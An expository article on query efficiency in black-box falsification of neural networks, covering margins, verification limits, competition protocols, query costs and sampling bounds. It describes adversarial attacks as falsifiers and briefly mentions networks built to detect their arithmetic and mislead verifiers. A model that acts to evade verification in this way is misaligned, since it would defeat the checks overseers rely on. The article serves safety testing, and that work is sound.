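# Query efficiency in black-box falsification of large neural networks

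## Falsification, verification and black-box access

Falsification is the search for an input on which a system breaks a stated requirement. To falsify a neural network, a tester runs it on one input after another, using the outputs so far to choose the next input, until an output breaks the requirement or the tester runs out of time or money. Verification instead tries to prove that no such input exists. In black-box falsification, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, either because the owner keeps the network's weights (the numbers set by training) private or because the network is too large to analyse from the inside. Sending one input and reading its output counts as one query. The query budget, the number of queries the tester can make, largely determines what a black-box search can find.

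### Specifications and margins

A network is a function $f$ that turns one list of numbers into another. A requirement on it, or specification, consists of a set $X$ of allowed inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that set. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, call these the pre-condition and the post-condition. A search needs more than a yes or no about the condition, so testers turn it into a single number, the margin $m(f(x))$. The margin is positive when the output meets the condition and negative when it breaks it, and it grows in size as the output moves away from the limit. The specification then reads

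$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad m(f(x)) > 0,$$

and a violation, or counterexample, is one $x$ in $X$ with a negative margin. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, and authors differ on which side to put it.)

Take a classifier that receives a photograph and returns one score for each class it knows; its label is the class with the highest score. Computers store the red, green and blue value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which testers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A common requirement is that no change of at most 8/255 per pixel may change the label. In other words, someone may move every colour value by up to eight steps, too little for most viewers to notice, and the network must still give the right answer. If $x_0$ is the original image, $y$ its correct class and $f_t(x)$ the score for class $t$, then $X$ contains every image whose colour values all lie within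 8/255 of those in $x_0$, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score:

$$m(f(x)) = f_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x).$$

Suppose the photograph shows an ambulance, and the network's score is 4.1 for "ambulance" and 3.3 for the runner-up, "fire engine". The margin is 0.8. If a slightly altered copy scores 3.6 for "ambulance" and 3.9 for "fire engine", the margin is −0.3 and the copy is a violation.

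This kind of specification is called local robustness, "local" because it covers only the neighbourhood of one image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so even this neighbourhood can contain roughly $10^{185{,}000}$ images. A test checks only one of them, which is why Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call standard testing insufficient where errors are intolerable.

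### One minimum, two tasks

The specification holds exactly when the minimum margin over $X$ is positive. Falsification can therefore be treated as minimising $m(f(x))$ over $x$ in $X$. The falsifier can stop as soon as it finds a negative margin, because the minimum is no larger than any observed margin and so must also be negative.

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) describe the standard loop for attacking an image classifier. The search starts from the original image. At each step, a generator proposes a candidate inside $X$, the attacker queries the network on it, and the candidate replaces the current image if its margin is lower. The loop stops at the first negative margin or when the query budget runs out. Most methods in this field differ in how the generator picks the next candidate.

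A verifier needs a lower bound $L$ on the margin over all of $X$. If $L$ is positive, the specification is proved. A verifier cannot get this bound from individual outputs alone, because the margin could be lower between the tested points. Verifiers therefore use the network's weights to propagate the whole set $X$ through the network, layer by layer, and compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output.

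A verifier is sound if it never reports a violated specification as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Fast verifiers are typically sound but incomplete. A small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how incompleteness arises. Let two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ range from −1 to 1, let one layer compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and let the next layer add the two results. The sum equals $2x_1$, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as unrelated numbers, each between −2 and 2, and so gives a range of −4 to 4. A specification requiring the sum to stay above −3 is true, but a verifier with only these intervals has to return "unknown". A complete verifier would split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each one (branch and bound), which takes exponential time in the worst case.

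Researchers also apply the words "sound" and "complete" to falsifiers, but with conflicting meanings. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a method complete if it answers "true" for every true specification. Under that definition, a search that answers "true" whenever it finds no violation is complete, because a true specification has no violations, but it is unsound. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) instead describes its own search as "sound but incomplete", probably meaning that every violation it reports is real but that it may miss some. It is less confusing to use both words only for verifiers and to say that a falsifier proves nothing when it fails to find a violation.

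### Checking a violation, and finding none

Anyone with access to the system can check a claimed violation by confirming that the input lies in $X$, running the system on it once and reading off the margin. It doesn't matter how the falsifier found the input. Verifiers use the same check because the ranges they compute are too wide, which sometimes produces a false alarm, a point that seems to break the specification but does not. The procedure in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) tests each apparent counterexample on the network. It splits further after a false alarm and stops once it finds a real counterexample.

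VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, uses replay to settle disagreements between tools. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If one tool reports a violation and another disagrees, the first must prove its claim. The organisers run the network on the input it supplies, in a fixed software environment.

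Rounding may change the sign of a margin very close to zero from one machine to another, though it doesn't affect a margin of −0.3. Computers carry a limited number of digits, and the result can depend on how many and on the order of operations. For example, Szász and colleagues point out that $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The 2026 competition therefore allows a small tolerance on outputs, but the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the replayed output satisfies the counterexample's conditions only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a rival that reported a proof.

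Rounding is a worse problem for proofs than for falsification. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic used to run them and change their behaviour in response. They misled every verifier the team tested, because the proofs were about an ideal network with exact arithmetic rather than the deployed one. Replaying a violation on the deployed system avoids this problem because it shows the failure on that system directly.

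An unsuccessful search establishes much less. A thousand queries without a violation show only that those thousand inputs satisfy the specification. The margin may still be negative in a small region that the search never sampled. SobolBox, a black-box falsifier entered in the competition, spreads its sample points evenly over the input region and then refines the most extreme ones by local optimisation. It can answer "unsat", the competition's term for a proved specification, but its description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) correctly labels that answer "high-confidence but unsound". More sampling raises confidence, but proving the absence of failures by sampling could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation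 of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

### From control systems to adversarial examples

The term "falsification" came to neural networks from the testing of control systems, such as cars, aircraft and robots, in simulation. Engineers often cannot prove that these systems meet their requirements. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) note in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the verification problem is undecidable for many practical cases, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance.

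The running example is a simulated car with an automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. A candidate input sets the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three, so the search runs over ten numbers. The margin, which this field calls robustness, is 120 minus the highest speed in the window. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a margin of +0.42, while full throttle throughout gives −0.21, which is a violation. A pass/fail result would not distinguish the first run from any other passing run, so it would provide no information about where to search next.

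The field has rules for combining the margins of a requirement with several parts. Two conditions joined by "and" get the smaller of their two margins, and a condition that must hold throughout a period gets its lowest margin over that period. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large numerical values can dominate the result, and that rescaling them requires knowing their range.

Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, have a separate history in security research. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently showed how to generate them for neural networks by following gradients. An adversarial example violates a local robustness specification, so an adversarial attack is a falsifier. Shriver and colleagues drew this connection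 and then tried to overcome its main limitation, which is that attacks handle only robustness.

Shriver and colleagues use the example of DroNet, a network that receives a grey image of 200 by 200 pixels from a drone's camera and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. One sensible requirement is that the steering angle stays within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever the probability of collision is at most 0.1. Existing verifiers failed to run on DroNet or could not finish in a reasonable time. Attacks could handle its size but could not express the requirement. Shriver and colleagues negated the requirement, which gave two cases, steering too far to one side or too far to the other. For each case, they added layers to the end of the network that classify an input as harmless or as a violation. Any attack that makes the extended network change its class has found a violation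 of the original requirement.

Researchers have since also used adversarial attacks on neural networks to falsify control systems. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) fits a neural network to data from a control system and attacks that network. Because the network only approximates the system, a violation found on the network must be confirmed by replaying it on the system.

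### Levels of access

What a tester can compute depends on what the system gives back.

| Access | What the tester sees | What the tester can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The final decision | Whether the margin at $x$ is positive or negative |
| Scores | A number for each class | The margin at $x$, and an estimate of its slope from further queries nearby |
| Gradients | Scores and the result of a backward pass | The slope of the margin at $x$ in every input coordinate |
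| Full weights | The whole network | All of the above, and bounds on the margin over all of $X$ |

When the network returns only labels, an attacker cannot tell how close an input came to changing the label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that already has a different label, usually far outside $X$, and move along the boundary between the two labels towards the original image. NIST names the Boundary Attack as the earliest such attack.

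Scores let a tester see the near miss and also estimate a slope, by changing one colour value a little, querying again and dividing the change in margin by the size of the step. Doing this for every colour value in the ambulance photograph takes 150,528 extra queries, whereas a tester with gradient access gets all the slopes from one backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from output to input. But gradients, like scores, describe the margin only at one point. To prove something about the whole of $X$, the tester needs the weights or a guarantee about the network from another source, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

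Definitions of "black-box" access differ. NIST and most papers on attacking classifiers include both label-only and score access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to a language model's scores for possible next words as "grey-box" and reserves "black-box" for access to its visible output, sometimes together with its written reasoning. The broader definition is more useful for falsification, because label-only and score-based searches both have to learn everything from queries.

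Outside testers of such models often get only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this is at the developer's discretion. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold further access. Charnock and colleagues explain that word scores can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that gradients and internal activations make the model easier to reverse-engineer.

A system can be called a black box because its internals are secret or because it is too complex to reason about explicitly. Corso and colleagues use the term in both senses, and in 2021 they put networks with millions or billions of parameters in the second category. Someone who owns such a network can still compute its gradients, but may lose that advantage once the network is part of a larger system. For example, a driving simulator may report whether the car crashed but provide no gradients through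 its physics.

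## What a model query costs and how efficiency is measured

The case for finding violations with few queries rests on four premises:

1. Testers can reach many deployed networks only by calling them.
2. Price, time, rate limits, simulator runs or physical trials limit how many calls they can make.
3. Exact proof does not reach these systems.
4. One violation that anyone can replay is conclusive.

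A tester who has the weights can use gradients, and one with unlimited free queries can use an inefficient search. The case for query efficiency therefore depends mostly on access and on the cost of a query, which varies enormously between systems.

### Access, proof and replay

Customers of the leading commercial models can query them but don't get their weights. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers can call the company's most capable generally available model through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

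Other developers do publish weights, so a tester with enough hardware can compute gradients through their networks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models, including open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as agents that worked through long computing tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The gradients stop at the terminal, just as they stop at the physics of a driving simulator, so the access premise largely holds for agents even when the weights are public.

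Exact proof, like computing gradients, requires a model's weights, so it cannot be done on closed models. Large open models provide the weights but are too large for exact proof.

A finite recording can disprove some requirements but not others. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which forbid some bad event, from liveness properties, which require some good event to happen eventually. One recorded collision disproves "the car never hits a pedestrian", but no finite recording can disprove "the car eventually reaches its destination", because the car might still arrive later. If the requirement includes a deadline, such as coming within 10 feet of the goal in the next 100 seconds, a 100-second recording is enough to show that the car failed.

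### From fractions of a cent to hundreds of dollars

The assumption that queries are expensive doesn't hold for a small image classifier on the tester's own hardware. A graphics card that processes 5,000 images a second can run 18 million queries in an hour for little more than the price of electricity. The tester usually has the weights too, and so has no practical reason to save queries. Experiments on small classifiers are still useful for trying out attacks meant for systems that charge for access.

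Providers of large language models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 is $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A query with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs 2.8 cents, and a million of them cost $28,000. Searches that change only the end of a long prompt cost less, because input that Anthropic has stored from an earlier call costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. Rate limits can restrict a search before its budget does. At 60 calls a minute, a million queries take more than eleven days.

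When the system under test is an agent, one query is a whole run. Li and colleagues gave each model up to three hours on each of 77 tasks. The average run contained about 262 calls to the model, took 94 minutes of model time and cost $48.41. Average cost per run ranged from $3.71 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $397.16 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These estimates use list prices with no discount for cached input, so actual bills could be lower. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a comparable spread, from $3.9 to $89.9 per task, for agents doing AI research and development. Testing agents is expensive even without a search for failures, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

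The main resource a simulator query uses is time. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), each driving simulation took 22.5 seconds, and 34,416 simulations took about 215 hours. An exhaustive search used for comparison took around 43 days. *CARLA-GS* (2026) reports that a run in the driving simulator CARLA usually takes under 60 seconds, but its method first needs about two hours to reconstruct each scene from camera images.

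Tests on real hardware are slower. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a rig that runs driving software on the kind of embedded computer used in cars, while a simulator supplies the traffic. Completing 1,000 runs takes an estimated 200 hours, or 12 minutes each, plus a few hours of preparation. The rig costs less than $5,000. A test car costs more than $50,000 before insurance, maintenance and safety staff, and a successful falsification may damage it.

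The table scales these figures up to 1,500 queries, made one after another.

| System under test | One query | 1,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on the tester's own graphics card (assumed speed) | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.2, short prompt and answer | $0.028 | $42 |
| Driving simulation in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* | 22.5 seconds | 9.4 hours |
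| Hardware rig in *FaultGene* | 12 minutes | 12.5 days |
| Agent run, average in Li and colleagues | $48.41 and 94 minutes | about $72,600 and 98 days |

The premise that queries are expensive is therefore weak for single short calls to a language model, at least for a tester with a modest budget and a search that needs only thousands of calls. It is strong for agents and hardware, where even a few hundred queries are a serious expense.

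Choosing which inputs to query also takes time and money. The falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues asks a language model to choose each input, and their evaluation cost roughly $100 in API fees. On the automatic transmission model, an iteration took 4.4 seconds with the fastest language model they tried and 81.8 seconds with the strongest. For one requirement on that model, the strongest language model needed 3.3 simulations on average, compared with 74.4 for uniform random sampling. If the language model accounted for nearly all of the 81.8 seconds, random sampling would still finish sooner whenever a simulation takes less than about four seconds.

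### What complicates the count

Many systems give random outputs. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a simulator may draw the behaviour of other drivers at random. If an input produces a violation with probability $p$ on each call, the chance of seeing at least one in $k$ calls is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each call has probability $p = 0.1$ of showing a violation, a tester needs 29 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Averaging noisy margins also takes many calls, since halving the random error requires four times as many. Benchmarks already use repeated runs. For example, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents in a terminal, gives each agent five attempts at each of 89 tasks, for a total of 445 runs. One bad answer is enough to refute the claim that a model never gives such answers, but checking that failures stay below 1% requires estimating the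 failure rate, which takes many more calls.

The system may change during the search. Anthropic's page lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and an interruption in access to Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards also redirect many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Testers looking for failures in those fields need to log which model produced each answer. Otherwise they may combine margins from two systems, and a violation found on one may not replay on the other.

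Some queries can run in parallel. A hundred machines could finish the 34,416 driving simulations in a little over two hours if the tester had chosen all the inputs beforehand. A search that waits for each result before choosing the next input gains nothing from the extra machines. Parallel queries can also be cheaper. Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists batch processing, for requests that need no immediate answer, at half the standard price. A sequential search could instead use the fast mode of Fable 5.2, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Two searches with the same number of queries can therefore differ greatly in time and cost, so a fair comparison also includes the number of rounds, meaning the times the search had to stop and wait for results.

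A tester may also have a faster but less accurate version of the system, such as a driving simulator with simpler physics. *SimFusion* (2026) uses this approach, called multi-fidelity simulation, for automated driving. Suppose a simple run takes 1 second and a full run takes 60. A search that makes 1,000 simple runs and then checks the 20 most promising inputs in full takes 2,200 seconds, about as long as 37 full runs. Reporting only the 20 full runs leaves out the simple runs, which took almost half of that time. Reporting 1,020 queries, as if every run were a full one, overstates the time by a factor of about 28.

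Comparisons with gradient-based search also need a conversion. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient step, which uses one of each, is equivalent to about three queries. This difference is small compared with the 150,528 extra queries that a score-based tester would need to estimate every slope for the ambulance photograph.

Outside neural networks, obtaining gradients can take considerable human work, which query counts do not include. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) describes zlscheck, a falsifier that computes gradients by automatic differentiation. To use it, its developers rewrote every model in the contest by hand in another programming language. They then replayed the violations on the original models and discarded any that did not recur.

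### The ARCH-COMP protocol

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, and its falsification category has published results since 2017. The 2026 benchmarks include an automatic transmission, a fighter jet's ground-collision avoidance system, a pacemaker, and two systems with neural network controllers, one that levitates a magnet and one that regulates a steam condenser. Under the rules in the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each tool attempts each requirement ten times, because most of the searches involve chance. A run ends when the tool finds a violation or reaches 1,500 simulations. The organisers report how many of the ten runs succeeded, and the mean and median number of simulations in the successful runs. Uniform random sampling is a baseline.

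Teams run their tools on their own computers, so running times are not comparable and the contest counts simulations instead. This measure best suits models that are slow to simulate. One entrant, ARIsTEO, is designed for models where a single simulation takes hours. At two hours each, 1,500 simulations would take 125 days.

The organisers replay the submitted inputs where their software supports the model. Rounding those inputs can cause a valid result to be rejected. In a model of an engine's fuel control, for example, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO found violations with throttle values just under the limit, but the results file rounded the values to 61.2, and the validator rejected them as forbidden inputs.

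The entrants count simulations differently. Khandait and colleagues note that ConBO-LS, a Bayesian optimiser, uses a single budget of 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements, while other tools get 1,500 for each requirement. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, stopped at 100. GLLMPro asks a language model for up to eight candidates at a time and counts only those it simulates, which is reasonable but leaves out the language model's computation. The size of FlexiFal's initial data set was chosen by trial and error, with the aim of finding the smallest that still led to a violation, and the reported count excludes any simulations used for that tuning. These differences matter little when one tool needs ten times as many simulations as another, but they make small gaps hard to interpret.

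### Means that leave out failures

A more serious problem is that the mean covers only successful runs. Suppose two tools are each capped at 100 queries per run. Tool A succeeds in one of ten runs, after 5 queries. Tool B succeeds in all ten, after 40 queries each time. The published means would be 5 and 40, which would make A look eight times as efficient. But A also used 900 queries on its nine failed runs, so it used 905 queries for its one success, while B used 40 per success.

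In general, let $r$ be the share of runs that succeed, $\bar{S}$ the mean number of queries in those runs, and $B$ the cap. If every failed run uses the whole budget, the cost per success is

$$\bar{S} + \frac{1-r}{r}\,B.$$

For tool A this gives $5 + 9 \times 100 = 905$. The second term counts the queries used in failed runs, which the published mean omits.

The contest's results include such cases. On one requirement for the magnet controller in 2026, ARIsTEO succeeded in three of ten runs, with a mean of 25.0 simulations, while uniform random sampling succeeded in all ten, with a mean of 38.6. ARIsTEO was faster by this measure, but it used 3,525 simulations per success if each failed run is counted at the cap of 1,500. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar result for a transmission requirement, where ARIsTEO had five successes with a mean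 of 24.4 and random sampling had ten with a mean of 74.4.

The figure of 3,525 simulations per success somewhat overstates how many ARIsTEO needs, because a sensible user would restart long before 1,500. The published mean and median imply that all three successes came within 50 simulations. Restarting after 50 would have reduced the figure to about 142, still more than three times that of random sampling. The number of simulations per success thus depends heavily on the cap, and a figure measured under one cap doesn't show how a tool would do under another.

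Lowering the cap also lowers the mean, because slow successes become failures and drop out of the average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a cap of 100 to save money and compared their results with those of tools capped at 1,500. They acknowledge that the lower cap may understate their success rate. It may also understate their mean. This affects their ranking less because they rank by success rate first and use the mean only to break ties.

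Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A tool that succeeds in all ten could plausibly have a true success rate of only 70%. The 2020 contest asked for 50 runs, which gave more precise success rates, but it capped each run at 300 simulations, which revealed less about difficult requirements.

The same bias appears in the cost of agents. Running GPT-6 Astra on Li and colleagues' benchmark cost an average of $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each task it did not. Dividing the total cost by the number of solved tasks gives $838 per solved task. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends reporting a cost per solved task together with the success probability, the cost of failures, the token budget and the treatment of invalid runs.

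### Success against budget

A better report shows, for every budget $b$ up to the cap, the share of runs that found a violation within $b$ queries. Failed runs stay in the denominator, so they lower the curve. Tool A's curve rises to 10% at 5 queries and stays there, while tool B's stays at zero until 40 queries and then jumps to 100%. Tool A is therefore the better choice for a budget of 20 queries, and tool B for a budget of 50. The curve also shows when to restart, because further queries in the same run rarely find a violation during a long flat stretch. Papers with room for only one number can give the median over all runs, counting failures as "more than the cap". Here the median is "more than 100" for A and 40 for B.

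Li and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for agents, and the ranking depended on the time budget. Hunyuan hy4 came fourth after three hours but would have come ninth after one. Hy4 looks efficient when the horizontal axis shows steps but slow when it shows minutes. It needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than the 68 of the higher-ranked GPT-5.6 Sol, but each of its steps took 141 seconds. For falsification, the axis should measure whatever the tester will run out of first, which may be simulations, dollars or hours.

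## How many queries it takes to find a violation or to rule one out

Finding a violation and proving that none exists can take very different numbers of queries, even on the same network. Both numbers depend on what the tester knows about the network beforehand. A network with one input and three neurons is enough to show why.

### A network with a narrow dip

Many neural networks consist of ReLUs, simple units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network in this example takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and combines three ReLUs into a margin:

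$$m(x) = 1 - 200\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.627) + 400\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.637) - 200\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.647).$$

Below 0.627 all three ReLUs return 0 and the margin is 1. The margin then falls with a slope of 200, reaches −1 at 0.637, climbs back to 1 at 0.647 and stays there. The margin is negative between 0.632 and 0.642, an interval of length 0.01. The tester does not know whether there is a dip or where it is.

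If 1% of inputs are violations and the tester picks inputs uniformly at random, the tester needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

Now suppose the tester knows that the margin changes by at most 200 per unit of change in the input. Such a bound is called a Lipschitz constant, written $L$. If a query returns a margin of 1, the margin cannot be negative within 1/200 = 0.005 on either side, so the query rules out a violation in an interval of length 0.01. A hundred queries at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995 cover the whole range, and if they all return 1, there is no violation. On this network, the 64th query, at 0.635, returns −0.6, which is a violation.

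Gradient descent usually cannot make progress from a random starting point, because the margin is flat outside the dip. Only 2% of random starting points have a non-zero gradient.

Someone who can read the weights needs only five queries to find a violation or rule one out. The margin consists of straight pieces, so its lowest value must be at one of the three kinks or at one of the two ends of the range.

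The same dip can be built with ten inputs, each between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be the centre of the dip, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate:

$$m(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}\!\left(2 - 200 \max_i |x_i - c_i|\right).$$

With one input and $c = 0.637$, this is the original function. With ten inputs, a few dozen ReLUs can compute it, and the violations fill a cube with sides of 0.01, which is $10^{-20}$ of the input region's volume.

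| | One input | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries for a 95% chance of a violation | 299 | about $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Queries to rule out a violation, given $L = 200$ and margins of 1 | 100 | $10^{20}$ |
| Chance that a random start has a non-zero gradient | 2% | about 1 in $10^{17}$ |

A graphics card that runs 5,000 queries a second would need more than 600 million years to run $10^{20}$ queries. Someone who can read the weights can still find $c$, because its coordinates appear as constants in the network's first layer.

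### The chance of a hit

The formula for repeated calls to a system with random outputs also applies to random sampling. If violations make up a share $p$ of the allowed inputs, $n$ independent queries find at least one with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. To keep the chance of missing every violation below $\eta$, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{p}.$$

For a 95% chance of success, $\ln(1/\eta)$ is about 3, so the tester needs roughly $3/p$ queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula and an average of $1/p$ queries to find the first violation.

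The number of inputs affects the formula only through $p$, which shrank from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-20}$ in the example because the dip was narrow in every direction. The tester does not have to sample uniformly. In general, $p$ is the probability of a violation under whatever distribution the tester draws from, so a good guess about where failures lie can raise it enormously.

Choosing each query based on earlier results does not help much with an isolated dip. A tester who sees only labels gets the same answer until a query hits the violation, so the queries could just as well be a list written in advance. If the dip is equally likely to be anywhere, each query on the list has about a 1% chance of hitting it, and $n$ queries have at most about an $n$% chance. A 95% chance therefore takes about 95 queries even with the best possible list. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses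 this kind of argument to bound the worst-case error of any adaptive safety test, and the bound stays above zero until the number of queries reaches $1/p$.

A tester who sees scores has a larger region to search for, since any margin below 1 reveals the dip. The whole dip is 0.02 wide, so 149 random queries give a 95% chance of landing in it, and a tester who knows its shape then needs one or two more to find a violation. With ten inputs, the dip has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times the volume of its negative part, but a 95% chance of landing in it still takes about $3 \times 10^{17}$ random queries.

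### Covering the input region

The count of 100 queries generalises in a similar way. If the margin at a point is $M$ and the Lipschitz constant is $L$, no violation can lie within a distance of $M/L$. With distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, the query clears a cube with sides of $2M/L$. Covering a region with $d$ inputs and sides of length $w$ then takes at least

$$\left(\frac{L\,w}{2M}\right)^d$$

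queries, if no query returns a margin above $M$. With fewer, some point remains uncleared, and a function with the same Lipschitz constant could dip below zero there while agreeing with every result so far. Neither luck nor adaptive choice of queries can lower this number.

Low-margin regions take many queries because each query there rules out violations only in a small area around it. Suppose the margin in the one-input example is 1 on nine-tenths of the range and 0.1 on the rest. The first part takes about 90 queries and the second about 100. With ten inputs, the second part takes about $10^{29}$ queries, a billion times as many as the first part does.

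The formula also has a threshold above which a proof takes many more queries, and the jump grows with the number of inputs. The ambulance photograph had a margin of 0.8, and the specification allowed each of its 150,528 colour values to change by up to 8/255. If the margin's Lipschitz constant is below 0.8 ÷ (8/255) = 25.5, the single query on the original photograph proves the specification. If the constant is 26 and no query returns more than 0.8, each query rules out violations only within a cube slightly smaller than the allowed region. That cube contains at most one of the region's $2^{150{,}528}$ corners, so the proof takes more than $10^{45{,}000}$ queries.

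The tester cannot learn $L$ from queries alone. The slope between two queries is a lower bound on $L$, but the function could be much steeper elsewhere. In the one-input example, any set of queries outside the dip is consistent with $L = 0$. A proof by covering therefore needs the weights, or a guarantee from someone who has them.

### Finding a minimum and certifying it

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, calculated how many extra queries a guarantee requires in black-box optimisation. They study maximising a function, which is equivalent to minimising a margin once the sign is reversed. After each query, an algorithm reports the best input so far and a bound on how far its value could be from the optimum. The bound must hold for every function that has the stated Lipschitz constant and agrees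 with the results so far. One can count queries until the best input's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, or until the algorithm can guarantee that it is.

These counts differ most for a constant function. Every input is optimal, so the first query finds the minimum. Guaranteeing that no other input is lower by more than $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ queries, because the algorithm has to check everywhere for a dip that deep.

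For a general function with minimum $m^*$, the number of queries needed for a guarantee is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, proportional to

$$\int_X \frac{dx}{\left(m(x) - m^* + \varepsilon\right)^d}.$$

An input adds more to the integral the closer its value is to the minimum. In the one-input example, guaranteeing the minimum to within 0.1 takes about 1,000 queries if the network is flat, with a margin of 1 everywhere. With the dip, the formula gives about 50. Once the search has found a margin near −1, each query that returns a margin of 1 rules out anything below −1.1 over an interval of 0.021. The corresponding interval for the flat network is 0.001.

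Bachoc and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better, even one designed with full knowledge of the function. Such an algorithm could query the minimum first, but it would still need more queries to rule out other functions that match the results so far. The proof requires $L$ to be larger than the function's steepest slope. If the two are equal and there are at least two inputs, some functions need only two queries, but a tester would rarely know the steepest slope exactly.

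A falsifier has an easier task than either kind of optimiser because it can stop at the first negative margin. Suppose the margin of a ten-input network depends only on the first input and has the original dip in that direction. Violations then make up 1% of the region, so 299 random queries have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the network has no dip, a tester who knows only that $L = 200$ still needs $10^{20}$ queries to prove that there is none.

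Falsification takes fewer queries than proof only when the tester accepts some risk of missing a violation. If a search is certain to find any existing violation within $n$ queries, then finding none after $n$ queries proves that none exists.

### When labels are enough for a proof

A label doesn't show how far a point is from the decision boundary, so a label-only query can rule out a violation only at the point queried. Proving that there are no violations elsewhere requires knowing what shapes the boundary can take. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, studied when such a proof is possible. In their setting, an outside certifier knows which class of models the classifier belongs to and can query its label at any point. The certifier must estimate the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong or that a permitted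 change could move across the boundary.

A simple case is a classifier that divides a plane with a straight line. Suppose the sizes of the changes to an input's two coordinates may add up to at most 1, so the permitted changes form a diamond around the input. If the line cuts through the diamond, it separates at least one corner from the centre. Querying the centre and the four corners therefore shows whether any permitted change alters the classification.

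If the permitted changes form a disc instead, no finite number of queries is enough. The line might cut off a sliver of the disc so thin that it contains none of the queried points, and a line just outside the disc would give those points the same labels. Ashtiani and colleagues proved this only for certifiers that make no random choices. They did so by answering each query so that a line through the disc and a line outside it both remain possible.

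With a small tolerance, a finite number of queries is enough for the disc. The certifier may give either answer when the line passes between radius 1 and radius $1 + \gamma$, so it can query just the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. The number of corners grows as $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. A tolerance of 1% requires 23 corners, and 0.01% requires about ten times as many.

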